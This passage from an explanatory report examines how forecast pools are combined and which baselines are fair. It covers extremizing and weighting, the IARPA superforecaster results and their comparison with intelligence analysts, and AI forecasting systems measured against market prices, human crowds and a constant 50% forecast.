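probability: 69.2 / 70.2 = 98.6%

An extremized pool can give any answer between these two, depending on the extremizing factor. A factor of 1 gives 70%, a factor of 2 gives odds of (7/3)² = 5.44, or about 84.5%, and a factor of 5 gives 98.6%. The factor is in effect an estimate of how many independent forecasters the group is equivalent to.

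The forecasts alone don't reveal which factor is right. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) illustrate this in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads, so each gives a probability of 2/3 that it is two-headed. The correct pooled forecast is 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw separate flips.

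It is possible to work out how each pool would score in this example over many draws. A forecaster who sees tails knows that the coin is fair and gives 0%. The expected Brier scores are:

| Forecast | Separate flips | Same flip |
|---|---|---|
| One forecaster | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Simple average | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.111 | 0.167 |
| Extremized pool, a = 2 | 0.100 | 0.180 |

With separate flips, a new method that scored 0.12 would beat the simple average but lose to two formulas that use the same forecasts. With a shared flip, extremizing makes the pool worse than a single forecaster.

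Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that any weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lies too close to the base rate. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, extended the proof to forecasts of any numerical quantity and explained the result in terms of variance. A calibrated forecaster who knows more gives forecasts that vary more from question to question, because knowledge moves them away from the base rate. Forecasts that used everyone's information would vary at least as much as those of the best-informed member, but a weighted average never varies more than that member's forecasts and nearly always varies less. They also note that the median has the same fault.

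Baron and colleagues gave two justifications in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). One is that each forecaster rightly hedges because of the missing evidence described above, but the group as a whole knows more. The other is that random errors pull the mean towards 50% because the probability scale has fixed ends. Someone who ought to say 95% can overshoot by at most 5 points but can undershoot by much more. These errors have little effect on the median, which may be why the median did so much better than the mean in the public survey. A simple average therefore tends to need a larger factor than a median of the same forecasts.

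Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge towards 50%, for example giving 60% when 85% would be right, and they suspect that training on human feedback causes this. Correcting this hedging also improves the forecasts of a model that answers alone, so the resulting gain is not evidence that pooling helps.

### Measuring from the base rate

Multiplying the log-odds by a factor greater than 1 moves every forecast away from 50%. This is the right direction only if someone with no evidence would start from 50%. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, and combining their evidence should raise the forecast. Multiplying the log-odds lowers it instead, because 30% is below 50%.

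They therefore define extremizing as a shift away from the base rate, b. In log-odds, one such rule is:

logit(P) = logit(b) + a × (mean of logit(pᵢ) − logit(b))

With a = 2, this raises the rain forecast from 30% to 42%. The usual rule would lower it to 16%, below the chance of rain on an ordinary day.

The error can be much larger for rare events, and the faults that overseers look for are often rare. Suppose 2% of a model's code submissions contain a hidden flaw, and several reviewers each give one submission a 20% chance of having one. The usual rule with a = 2 lowers this to 6%, while applying the same factor relative to the 2% base rate raises it to 75%. The 75% is right only if the reviewers noticed different warning signs. If they all noticed the same sign, the answer would be 20%, so 6% is wrong either way.

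Extremizing from 50% never moves a forecast across 50%, so it can't change a yes-or-no verdict with a 50% threshold. For a claim about accuracy, the log-odds mean and the usual extremized pool are therefore the same baseline. Extremizing from another base rate can change verdicts, as it does for the code submission.

### Why the simple average is hard to beat

A pool that weights its members by skill can do worse than one that weights them equally, even though it should do better in theory. The researcher has to estimate the weights from past results, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of weighting.

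Take the earlier case of two forecasters with independent errors, and let their expected squared errors be 1.0 and 1.5. The best possible weights are 0.6 and 0.4:

best weights: 0.6² × 1.0 + 0.4² × 1.5 = 0.600  
equal weights: 0.5² × 1.0 + 0.5² × 1.5 = 0.625  
weights of 0.7 and 0.3: 0.7² × 1.0 + 0.3² × 1.5 = 0.625  
weights of 0.8 and 0.2: 0.8² × 1.0 + 0.2² × 1.5 = 0.700

One forecaster's squared error is 50% larger than the other's, yet perfect weights improve on equal ones by only 4%. Missing the best weight by 0.1 in either direction eliminates that gain. If the errors follow a bell curve, weights estimated from about 20 past questions typically miss by that much. Larger groups need more weights, and the members' relative skill may change after the researcher estimates it. Petropoulos and colleagues observe that simple forecasting methods are less prone to overfitting, or mistaking accidents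 in past data for lasting patterns.

A language model can also weigh the forecasts, by reading them all with their reasoning and deciding on a final figure. Alur and colleagues tried this with ten runs of their AI forecaster on each question. The simple average of the ten scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. A model that read the ten and wrote its own forecast scored 0.1168, and a model that picked the best of the ten scored 0.1191. The models' written reasoning showed that they gave too much weight to outliers.

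One supervising model did beat the average, scoring 0.1125, an improvement of 0.0015. It looked for disagreements among the ten runs, searched the news to settle them, and replaced the average only when it was highly confident. The average didn't include the evidence from these searches, so the improvement may have come from the extra searching rather than better pooling. It is also smaller than the gap between the two scores Alur and colleagues give for using a single run, 0.1182 and 0.1199. A single run is noisier than a pool of ten, but 0.0015 could still be mostly chance.

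### Fitting the factor on separate questions

Extremizing requires only one number, so it is less exposed to estimation error than a full set of weights. A researcher who chooses that number on the test questions can still create a gain out of nothing. Suppose a pool gives 70% on each of ten questions, and 70% is exactly right. By luck, nine of the ten events happen, which has about a 12% chance. The factor that fits these ten questions best is 2.6, which turns 70% into 90%:

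score on the ten questions at 70%: 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.49 = 0.13  
score on the ten questions at 90%: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09  
expected score on new questions at 70%: 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21  
expected score on new questions at 90%: 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25

The researcher would report an improvement of 0.04. On new questions, the same factor makes the pool worse by 0.04, leaving it no better than a constant forecast of 50%.

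The risk shrinks as the number of questions grows. If a pool's forecasts are all near 30% or 70% and the right factor is 1.7, a factor fitted on 100 questions has a standard error of about 0.3. With 25 questions the standard error is 0.6, so the fitted factor could easily come out at 1.1 or 2.3.

Alur and colleagues report how different ways of choosing the factor affect a real forecaster. They applied Platt scaling, a standard correction that multiplies a forecast's log-odds by a number and may also add a constant, to the simple average of their ten runs. Platt scaling is the same as extremizing when it is applied to the log-odds mean and no constant is added.

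| Choice of factor | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No rescaling | 0.1140 |
| √3 (about 1.73), a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 | 0.1076 |
| Fitted on the same benchmark, leaving out the question being scored | 0.1071 |
| Fitted on a different benchmark | 0.1104 |

The published value did nearly as well as a factor fitted to the benchmark itself. A factor fitted on a different benchmark still helped, but lost nearly half of the gain. Isotonic regression, a more flexible correction that can fit any rising curve, scored 0.1134 when fitted on the different benchmark, hardly better than no correction. Satopää and colleagues warn that improvised extremizing methods are prone to overfitting, and these results suggest that the risk grows with the number of values to fit.

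A fair procedure keeps fitting and testing apart:

1. Split the questions by date into fitting and test questions, as when choosing a best member.
2. Choose the caps, and estimate the base rate from the fitting questions.
3. For the method and the baseline separately, try factors from 1 to 3 in steps of 0.1, and keep the one with the best Brier score on the fitting questions. Starting at 1 leaves open the possibility that extremizing doesn't help.
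4. Fix these choices and score both arms once on the test questions.
5. Report the factors, along with each arm's score before and after rescaling.

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise chose all of their AI forecaster's settings on a validation set and tested it only on later questions. If only a few dozen past questions are available, a published extremizing factor such as √3 is safer than a fitted one.

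### When an extremized pool is the fair baseline

The extremized pool matters most for testing the claim that interaction adds something. Suppose five models each read a different part of a long file, and each reports a 70% chance that the file contains evidence of fraud. After discussion, they settle on 85%. The discussion seems to add 15 points of confidence compared with the simple average, but only half a point compared with an extremized pool with a factor of 2, which gives 84.5% without any discussion. If discussion does no better than this pool over many questions, exchanging reasons has added nothing beyond what the formula provides.

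An extremized pool is a fair baseline here because the members started with different evidence. It also requires either enough past questions of the same kind to choose an extremizing factor, or a published factor that the researcher adopts before seeing the outcomes. When neither is available, the simple average, the median and the log-odds mean are better choices because they have no parameters to fit.

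Extremizing is much harder to justify for models that share training data and read the same document. If five such models all give 70%, they may be repeating one mistake. If the event doesn't happen, the simple average scores 0.7² = 0.49, and the pool with a = 2 scores 0.845² = 0.71. The title of Kohli's study of nine AI judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, suggests that a panel of models may hold little independent evidence. The same caution applies to forecasts made after a discussion, because the members have already shared their evidence and extremizing would count it again.

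Rescaling can still help such a group. It improved the average of ten runs of a single system in Alur and colleagues' study, probably by correcting the models' hedging. A researcher can measure how much of the improvement comes from pooling by comparing the rescaled pool with a single run that has also been rescaled.

### Rescaling both sides

If one arm of a comparison gets a correction after its forecasts are in, the other arm must get it too. Each arm should have its own correction factor, fitted on the same past questions, because one may hedge more than the other. If a forecaster is already calibrated, the correction won't improve its forecasts, and its fitted factor should be close to 1.

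A well-known claim about AI forecasting did not follow this rule. In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting*, Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared it with the crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus over 177 events. They reported an accuracy of 87.7% (±1.4 points), against 87.0% for the crowd, and called the system superhuman. *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*, the technical report behind the announcement by Phan, Khoja, Mazeika and Hendrycks, gives the Brier scores. The system scored 0.0999 before Platt scaling and 0.0934 after it, and the crowd scored 0.0952 without scaling.

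neither side rescaled: 0.0999 − 0.0952 = 0.0047, so the crowd leads  
only the AI rescaled: 0.0934 − 0.0952 = −0.0018, so the AI leads

The rescaling reversed the result. In *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), the forecasting company FutureSearch asked whether the system would still win if the human forecasts were also rescaled. FutureSearch sells a competing product and disclosed the conflict of interest, but the question is a good one. Rescaling improved the AI's score by 6.5%, and the crowd's score would need to improve by only about 2% to match it. Whether rescaling would improve the crowd's score that much depends on how well calibrated the crowd already was.

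Halawi reran the system on 324 newer questions, and it scored 0.195 against the crowd's 0.141, according to a comment on the forum version of the announcement, *AI forecasting bots incoming* (2024). Other commenters found that the search engine's date filter could let through articles updated after the event, so the original test may have leaked some answers. One commenter wanted someone else to check the rerun before trusting it. If the rerun is right, the crowd's lead of 0.054 is far larger than any change rescaling made to the original scores.

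Alur and colleagues handled the same issue better. Without rescaling, the version of their system with the searching supervisor also trailed its human baseline, scoring 0.1125 against 0.1110 for the superforecasters' median. Rescaling by the factor of √3 improved its score to 0.1076. They then rescaled the human baseline as well, remarking that a fair comparison arguably requires it, and tried a range of factors, of which 1.72 was the best. Choosing that factor on the test questions favoured the humans, because the AI's factor was fixed in advance. The AI still scored better, although Alur and colleagues describe the two as statistically indistinguishable.

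## How weak baselines inflated gains in human forecasting tournaments

Superforecasters now serve as a human baseline for AI systems on benchmarks such as ForecastBench. They earned their reputation in a tournament that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, held from 2011 to 2015. According to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* page, the programme (ACE) aimed to make intelligence forecasts more accurate by finding better ways to collect, weight and combine analysts' judgments. Five research teams competed over four seasons of about nine months each.

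The questions concerned events such as elections, conflicts and economic shifts. One was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. *Crowd Prediction Systems* counts 482 questions that resolved over the four seasons, and the typical question stayed open for 82 days.

IARPA used the original version of the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between forecast and outcome for every possible answer. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event that happens is off by 0.4 on "yes" and by 0.4 on "no", so the score is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. On yes-or-no questions, tournament scores are therefore twice as large as scores on the 0-to-1 scale, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5 instead of 0.25.

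The official baseline was the unweighted average of a control group's forecasts. IARPA wanted teams to beat it by 20% in the first year and 50% in the fourth (Kokotajlo, 2019, *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*).

The Good Judgment Project won every year. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), its leaders, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, credit five practices. The project looked for talent among thousands of volunteers, trained people in probabilistic reasoning, put them in teams, and moved the top 2% of each season, the superforecasters, into elite teams. It then pooled the forecasts with an algorithm that discounted old forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records, and extremized the result. The control average used none of these practices, so a gain over it measures their combined effect.

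### One project, several baselines

Kokotajlo collected the gains that Tetlock reported in talks and in the book *Superforecasting*. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler add a comparison with the rival teams. Both work for Good Judgment, the company that continues the project's work.

| Forecasts | Baseline | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| The project's official forecasts, first year | Average of the official control group | 60% |
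| The project's official forecasts, second year | Average of the official control group | 78% |
| The project's forecasts | The four other ACE teams | 35% to 72% |
| Forecasters in teams | Individuals working alone | 23% |
| Ordinary teams | The "wisdom of the crowd" | about 10% |
| The project's prediction market | Ordinary teams | about 20% |
| Teams of superforecasters | The project's prediction market | 15% to 30% |

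A gain of 60% means a Brier score 60% lower than the baseline's. The percentage also depends on which score is the denominator. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* gives superforecasters a score of 0.102 on central bank decisions and the betting site Polymarket 0.126, and calls Polymarket roughly 24% worse. Under the tournament's convention, which would divide the difference by Polymarket's score, the superforecasters were 19% better.

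The last three rows of the table can be combined into one rough scale. If the crowd scores 100, ordinary teams score 90, the market scores 72, and teams of superforecasters score between 50 and 61. The same superforecasters could therefore claim a gain of 15% to 30% over the market or 39% to 50% over the crowd.

The control average seems to have been easy to beat. In the second year the project's best individual, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, more than 60% better than the control group, which means the control average scored above 0.35. Random guessing would have scored about 0.53 on the tournament's early questions, so the control average's error was at most about a third lower than a guesser's.

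The 78% is hard to check without the underlying scores. *Superforecasting* also seems to say that Lorch beat the project's algorithm that year, which Kokotajlo calls almost a contradiction. If the algorithm scored worse than Lorch's 0.14 and still beat the control average by 78%, the control average must have been above 0.63, which is worse than guessing. The two statements probably refer to different questions or different versions of the algorithm.

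The comparison of teams with individuals is much cleaner, because the project randomly assigned people to work alone or together, and teams did better in all four years. However, the 23% figure is based on members' own scores, which can improve simply because their forecasts converge. The lead of about 10% over the crowd better indicates what teams added to a pooled forecast. The project also assigned training at random, and this training took less than an hour and improved scores by 6% to 11%.

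### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the project's top forecasters had performed about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. The claim spread widely, and people who repeat it usually cite an unpublished study by Seth Goldstein, who managed ACE at IARPA, and three co-authors.

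The analysts in that study traded on the Intelligence Community Prediction Market. A prediction market lets people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. This one ran on a classified network and used points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that it took in about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people between 2010 and 2020.

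Goldstein's team compared the intelligence analysts' market with the Good Judgment Project on 139 questions from the tournament's third year. The project's best algorithm scored 0.15 and the market 0.23, where lower is better, a gain of 34.7% calculated from the unrounded scores. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a literature review by a research consultancy, gives the most detailed criticism of how people use this result. It accepts the figure but disputes nearly every term in the popular version of the claim.

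The algorithm that produced the winning forecasts drew on the project's ordinary forecasters as well as its superforecasters, and Good Judgment confirmed to the reviewers that the study contained no pool made up only of superforecasters. The baseline was a market price, which already combines many analysts' views, and not the average analyst that Ignatius had described.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project's algorithm selected recent forecasts, weighted people by their accuracy, expertise and psychometric profile, and extremized the result. The analysts' market did none of these things explicitly. The project beat the analysts by a third with this algorithm. When the study used the project's own prediction market instead, the project did only about as well as the analysts, and when it used the plain average of the project's forecasters, the project did notably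 worse.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* also supports the tie. It reports scores of 0.211 and 0.245 for two markets that the project ran in the same season, on 147 questions, and the analysts' 0.23 lies between them. This is a rough check because the question sets only partly overlap.

The researchers also picked the winning algorithm from about twenty after the results were in, so its score includes some luck, as does the score of the best member chosen in hindsight. Goldstein's team replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the winner. An algorithm 2% less accurate would have scored about 0.153, still 33% better than the analysts' market. This largely resolves the concern about picking the winner, although similar scores from algorithms that use the same forecasts are not independent confirmation. The reply doesn't address the mismatch in pooling.

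technicalities and colleagues suspect that the better pooling method explains much of the gap, because the project's market and its best algorithm drew on more or less the same people. That is doubtful. In the third season all the superforecasters were working in team polls, so the project's markets had none of them. The algorithm could use their forecasts and gave accurate people extra weight. The difference between the project's market and its algorithm therefore reflects who was forecasting as well as how the project combined the forecasts.

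Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler explain that nobody ran a like-for-like test because the project had no market of superforecasters until the fourth year, while the comparison with the analysts dates from the third. In the fourth year, Good Judgment's chief data scientist found no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters' market and the algorithm that had beaten the analysts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler call these two comparisons together the closest available evidence. That evidence is limited because failing to find a difference doesn't show that the market and the algorithm performed equally well, and the second comparison didn't include the analysts.

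The fourth season allows a rough estimate. A market of superforecasters scored 0.173 that year, and a market of ordinary volunteers scored 0.215. If the analysts' market had again matched the ordinary volunteers, superforecasters using the same kind of system would have beaten it by about 20%. The figure uses no forecasts from analysts, so it is only a plausible guess.

Even a fair contest between the two groups would not have settled whether generalists beat experts. In a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues, Christian Ruhl noted that analysts specialize, but the questions covered the whole world. A specialist in the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. The volunteers also received gift certificates worth $250 for making at least 25 forecasts. Classified markets, meanwhile, tend to have few active traders.

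Ignatius cannot have relied on the complete study because, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out, fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when the column appeared. They suggest the figure may come from the second year, but they don't know what Ignatius saw.

The baselines are easy to confuse. A reader on the forum thread *What was the result of the IARPA prediction contest (2010-2015)?* had believed for years that the official control group was the classified analysts. Researchers have been careless too. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a 2024 paper co-written by Mellers and Tetlock, still cites Goldstein's study as showing that elite forecasters in team polls were more accurate than professional analysts. Samotin and colleagues describe the result more accurately, writing that ACE's forecasts beat those of the analysts' market.

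### Markets and polls trade places

The project's own experiments show that the pooling formula can change which method ranks first. For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to either a prediction market or polls, in which people state probabilities. Over two seasons and 261 events, the market was more accurate than the simple average of the polls. After the researchers discounted old forecasts, weighted people by past performance and recalibrated the result, team polls beat the market.

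Anyone who compared the market only with the simple average would have concluded that trading makes forecasts more accurate. Some of the market's apparent advantage may have come from old forecasts in that average. A trader who sees news can move the price at once, but a simple average still includes forecasts that people have not updated for weeks. Discounting old forecasts makes the polls and the market more comparable. The polls' largest advantage over the market came early in long-running questions.

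The market in that study was also fairly weak. Its traders could deal only with one another, which works badly when few are active. In the third season, the project compared this design with a market in which an automated trader always offers a price, and the automated version's score was 14% better. A poll that narrowly beats the older design might lose to the newer one.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* used the better market for its main comparison, on 136 questions from the fourth season:

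| Method | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of team polls | 0.228 | 0.166 |
| Prediction market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Weighted and extremized team polls | 0.203 | 0.156 |

Among ordinary forecasters, the market's score again falls between the scores of the two ways of pooling the polls. Among superforecasters, even the simple average scores slightly better than the market. The difference between the market and the weighted polls is not statistically significant in either group, and the paper treats the two systems as tied.

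The weighted polls had another advantage because their algorithm extremized the forecasts, while the market price was not adjusted. *Crowd Prediction Systems* therefore also reports results with the superforecasters' market price extremized. A factor of 1.32, which had worked best on the previous season's market, lowers the market's score from 0.173 to 0.161 and reduces the polls' lead from 0.017 to 0.005. A factor chosen in hindsight would have reduced the lead to 0.002.

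Kokotajlo reports that an expert told him later data made the success of extremizing in the tournament look like a fluke. The factor of 1.32 came from one season and helped in the next, which is some evidence against that view. However, both seasons used the same kinds of questions and forecasters.

### A market against written reports

Most intelligence analysts write reports instead of trading in markets, so comparing a prediction market with those reports would be a better measure of its value to an agency. Stastny and Lehner (2018) attempted this in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*. They took 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports and posted them as questions on the analysts' market.

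The reports used phrases such as "we cannot rule out" and seldom gave numbers, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read them and estimate how likely each report implied the event was. The readers first stated their own forecast, then read the report and estimated its implied probability, then adjusted that probability for recent news, and finally updated their own forecast. Each question had between one and four readers.

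The market's probabilities differed from the outcome by 0.302 on average, and the reports' implied probabilities by 0.416. Stastny and Lehner recognized that fresher information might explain the market's lead, since the questions went up at least 13 days after the reports came out. But the lead was smallest for the longest delays, at 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days compared with 0.170 for delays of 10 to 35 days. When the readers adjusted the reports' probabilities for recent news, the average error fell only to 0.394, which left most of the gap.

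Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate...*, objected that the baseline partly measured the readers. Mandel reanalyzed the data using Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Reports, as the readers interpreted them | 0.252 |
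| Reports, adjusted for recent news | 0.238 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

Before opening the reports, the readers forecast about as accurately as the market. Afterwards they were slightly more accurate, although the difference could be chance. Each reader forecast alone, so the study gives little support to the idea that the market won through the wisdom of crowds.

Mandel also found that the readers' interpretations followed their personal views. The two sets of probabilities had a correlation of 0.52, and the readers who were the best forecasters also produced the most accurate interpretations. Stastny and Lehner had noticed the influence but considered it small. In their test, 61% of interpretations leaned the same way as the reader's own view, compared with the 50% expected if there were no link.

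Some of this correlation would exist even if the readers interpreted the reports perfectly, because the reports and the readers were responding to the same events. The link between individual readers' scores is even weaker evidence, because there were only five readers and they answered different sets of questions, so a reader who got harder questions would score badly on both measures. More fundamentally, the readers often disagreed about what a report meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with more than one reader, their interpretations differed by at least 50 percentage points.

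Stastny and Lehner defend the method by saying that earlier studies forced experts to give numbers, which was arguably unfair to people who normally write in words. Their aim of testing the reports in their natural form is reasonable, since policymakers also have to interpret vague wording. But the result measures the accuracy of the reports as people read them, so an agency can't use it to determine whether the report writers' own forecasts were any worse than the market's.

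The market's win looks less impressive against a floor baseline. Stastny and Lehner's calibration results imply that only 18 of the 99 events happened. A constant forecast of 20% would have had a Brier score of about 0.15, well below the market's 0.188 (lower is better). Nobody knew the base rate in advance, but any constant forecast up to about 37% would have beaten the market. The reports, at 0.252, did no better than a constant 50%. These comparisons are approximate because Mandel's scores count a question more than once if it had several readers. The market's forecasts did contain some information, since all six events rated above 80% happened, but they were too high for most of the others.

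Mandel proposes giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who work in the conventional way. Some analysts would state numerical probabilities, and others would use the intelligence community's seven approved phrases, which researchers would convert into probabilities by a fixed rule. The baseline would then no longer depend on how readers interpret the analysts' words.

### People, aggregation and the choice of comparison

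The fourth season's scores make it possible to separate the effect of better forecasters from that of better pooling. The simple average of ordinary forecasters scored 0.228 and the weighted, extremized pool of superforecasters 0.156, a gain of 0.072, or 32%. The split depends on which change comes first:

better people first: 0.228 − 0.166 = 0.062 from people, then 0.166 − 0.156 = 0.010 from aggregation  
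better aggregation first: 0.228 − 0.203 = 0.025 from aggregation, then 0.203 − 0.156 = 0.047 from people

People account for between 65% and 86% of the gain, and aggregation accounts for the rest. The range is wide because weighting forecasters is partly a way of selecting them. In the ordinary teams, the algorithm gave the most accurate forecaster about 16 times the weight of the median one, so it already captured some of the benefit of selection. The share for people also includes whatever superforecasters gained from working with one another. The project had chosen the superforecasters using earlier seasons' questions, so this share is not a product of hindsight.

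The 60% gain over the official control group is harder to divide. It came in the first season, before the project had any superforecasters. Suppose that training cut the error by 11% and teamwork by 23%, the largest figures reported for each, and that aggregation cut it by the 11% seen among ordinary forecasters in the fourth season:

remaining error: 0.89 × 0.77 × 0.89 = 0.61, a gain of 39%

About a third of the 60% gain remains unexplained. The algorithm may have helped more in the first year, or the control group may have been less skilled or less active than the project's volunteers. If the control group was weaker, that part of the gain came from IARPA's choice of comparison.

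The project's market is the most useful reference point for the 34.7% lead over the analysts. It did about as well as the analysts' market, so there is no sign that ordinary volunteers were better forecasters than analysts. The lead came from identifying the best volunteers, giving them more weight and extremizing the result, and the published scores don't show how much each step contributed. An agency could have taken the same steps with its own analysts, but nobody tested this.

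The market beat the written reports by 0.064 (0.252 − 0.188), but it beat analysts forecasting alone by only 0.006. The other 0.058 is the gap between the analysts' own forecasts and their interpretations of the reports. The study can't show how much of that gap came from the report authors' errors and how much from turning their words into numbers.

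## AI forecasters against market prices, single models and human crowds

Most leading AI forecasting systems are ensembles that pool several models or several runs of one model, and many also search the news before answering. Researchers have compared these systems with a constant forecast of 50%, market prices that anyone could copy, the median of a human crowd, and a single strong model.

### Fifteen models against a constant 50%

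Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models to estimate the probability of 254 statements from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models could not search the internet. A model may remember the outcome of an event from before its training data ended, so Douven drew the main results from 94 statements that resolved after 1 September 2025, which was after every model's training data ended. Of these, 44 turned out true and 50 false.

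Douven tested ordinary pools and two that learn from past results. Logistic regression gives each model a weight, which can be negative, and turns the weighted sum into a probability. A neural network can combine the models in more complicated ways. Both learned from 160 older questions. Douven also found a short formula that imitates the network and uses only two of the models.

| Forecast | Brier score | Compared with always saying 50% |
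|---|---|---|
| Median of the 15 models | 0.343 | 0.093 worse |
| Simple average | 0.313 | 0.063 worse |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.014 worse |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | |
| Two-model formula | 0.243 | 0.007 better |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.009 better |

Douven reports that both learned pools beat every individual model and every ordinary pool, and that logistic regression cut the simple average's error by 23%. Both statements are true, but Douven doesn't compare the scores with a constant 50%. That comparison accounts for most of the gain:

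logistic regression over the simple average: 0.313 − 0.241 = 0.072  
constant 50% over the simple average: 0.313 − 0.250 = 0.063

Ignoring all 15 models would have produced nearly nine-tenths of the improvement. The neural network did worse than ignoring them.

A pool can gain this much just by learning to make less confident forecasts. The simple average had almost no ability to tell true statements from false ones, since it gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one only 49.8% of the time. Forecasts without information score worse the further they are from 50%, and a score of 0.313 implies that these were typically about 25 percentage points away. Moving a forecast of 75% back to 50% worsens the score by 0.19 when the event happens and improves it by 0.31 when it doesn't.

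The results for individual questions fit this explanation for logistic regression. A constant 50% forecast beats the average whenever the average is on the wrong side of 50%, as it was on 46 of the 94 questions. Logistic regression also beat the average on 46 questions. The two-model formula is always cautious because it applies the logistic function to the difference between Gemini Pro's probability and Claude Haiku's. Its forecasts can only range from 27% to 73%, and if Gemini Pro's probability is 70% and Claude Haiku's is 50%, it gives 55%. Its score also slightly overstates its accuracy, since 48 of the 94 test questions were in the data Douven used to derive the formula.

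The learned pools seem to have captured some information that the simple average missed. Given a random true statement and a random false one, logistic regression rated the true one more probable 63.3% of the time, and the neural network did so 65.7% of the time. Chance would give 50%, with a standard error of about 6 points. The network also beat the average on 62 of the 94 questions, which caution alone would not easily explain. Douven's data therefore support the claim that learned weights improve on equal ones, but the forecasts were barely more useful than a coin flip. A better control would be the simple average with one correction factor fitted on the same 160 older questions, which would probably have scored close to 0.25.

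The constant 50% baseline also changes how to read Douven's comparison with the human market. On 208 of the questions, the models' average had an error of 0.266, twice the 0.132 of the market price in August 2025. Answering 50% to every question would have given 1.9 times the market's error. About three-quarters of those questions had already closed by August 2025, so their market prices were closing prices, which reflected nearly all the news.

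The models probably did poorly in large part because they had no access to news. Alur and colleagues tested their AIA Forecaster live on 64 markets that closed within days, and it scored 0.361 without search and 0.100 with it. Douven's results are evidence about models that answer from memory, and most serious forecasting systems no longer do that.

### Copying the market price

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half come from data series such as share prices, and half from forecasting sites such as Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket. For the questions from forecasting sites, entrants see the site's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Anyone can get a respectable score by repeating that price, so copying it is the minimum baseline for these questions.

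Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a copier would score, using 423,396 forecasts and the benchmark's own scoring code. Dominus is a pseudonym, but the post gives its method in full. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B) for a Brier score of B after an adjustment for difficulty. Higher is better, and always saying 50% gives 100 × (1 − 0.5) = 50. The scores on market questions in August 2026 were:

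| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's own models, price hidden | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own models, price shown | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Median of the superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Best AI system, from the company Cassi AI | 76.6 |

ForecastBench runs its own models twice on identical questions, once with the market price and once without. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs. With the price, the models beat a constant 50% forecast by 18.1 points, compared with 1.5 points without it. They would have scored another 2.8 points higher by repeating the price as their forecast.

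Alur and colleagues found the same pattern on 76 market questions from an early round. A model without search had a Brier score of 0.116 on its own and 0.103 when given the market price, but the price alone scored 0.096. Their system with search scored 0.085 on its own and 0.075 with the price, so a good search system could beat copying the price on those questions.

Dominus then tested the 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, resampling each one's questions 2,000 times to see how much its score depended on luck. If all 527 were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would still look significantly better by chance, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entrants were significantly worse than the market price and none was significantly better.

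Dominus describes the 442 as worse than the price they were given, but the test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer. The older price has a Brier score about 0.008 worse, so a forecaster that copied it exactly would also do worse than the newer price. A simpler count from the public leaderboard does use the price in the prompt, and 204 of 273 entries (75%) scored no higher than copying that price would. The newer price is arguably the right baseline anyway for entrants that can look up live prices.

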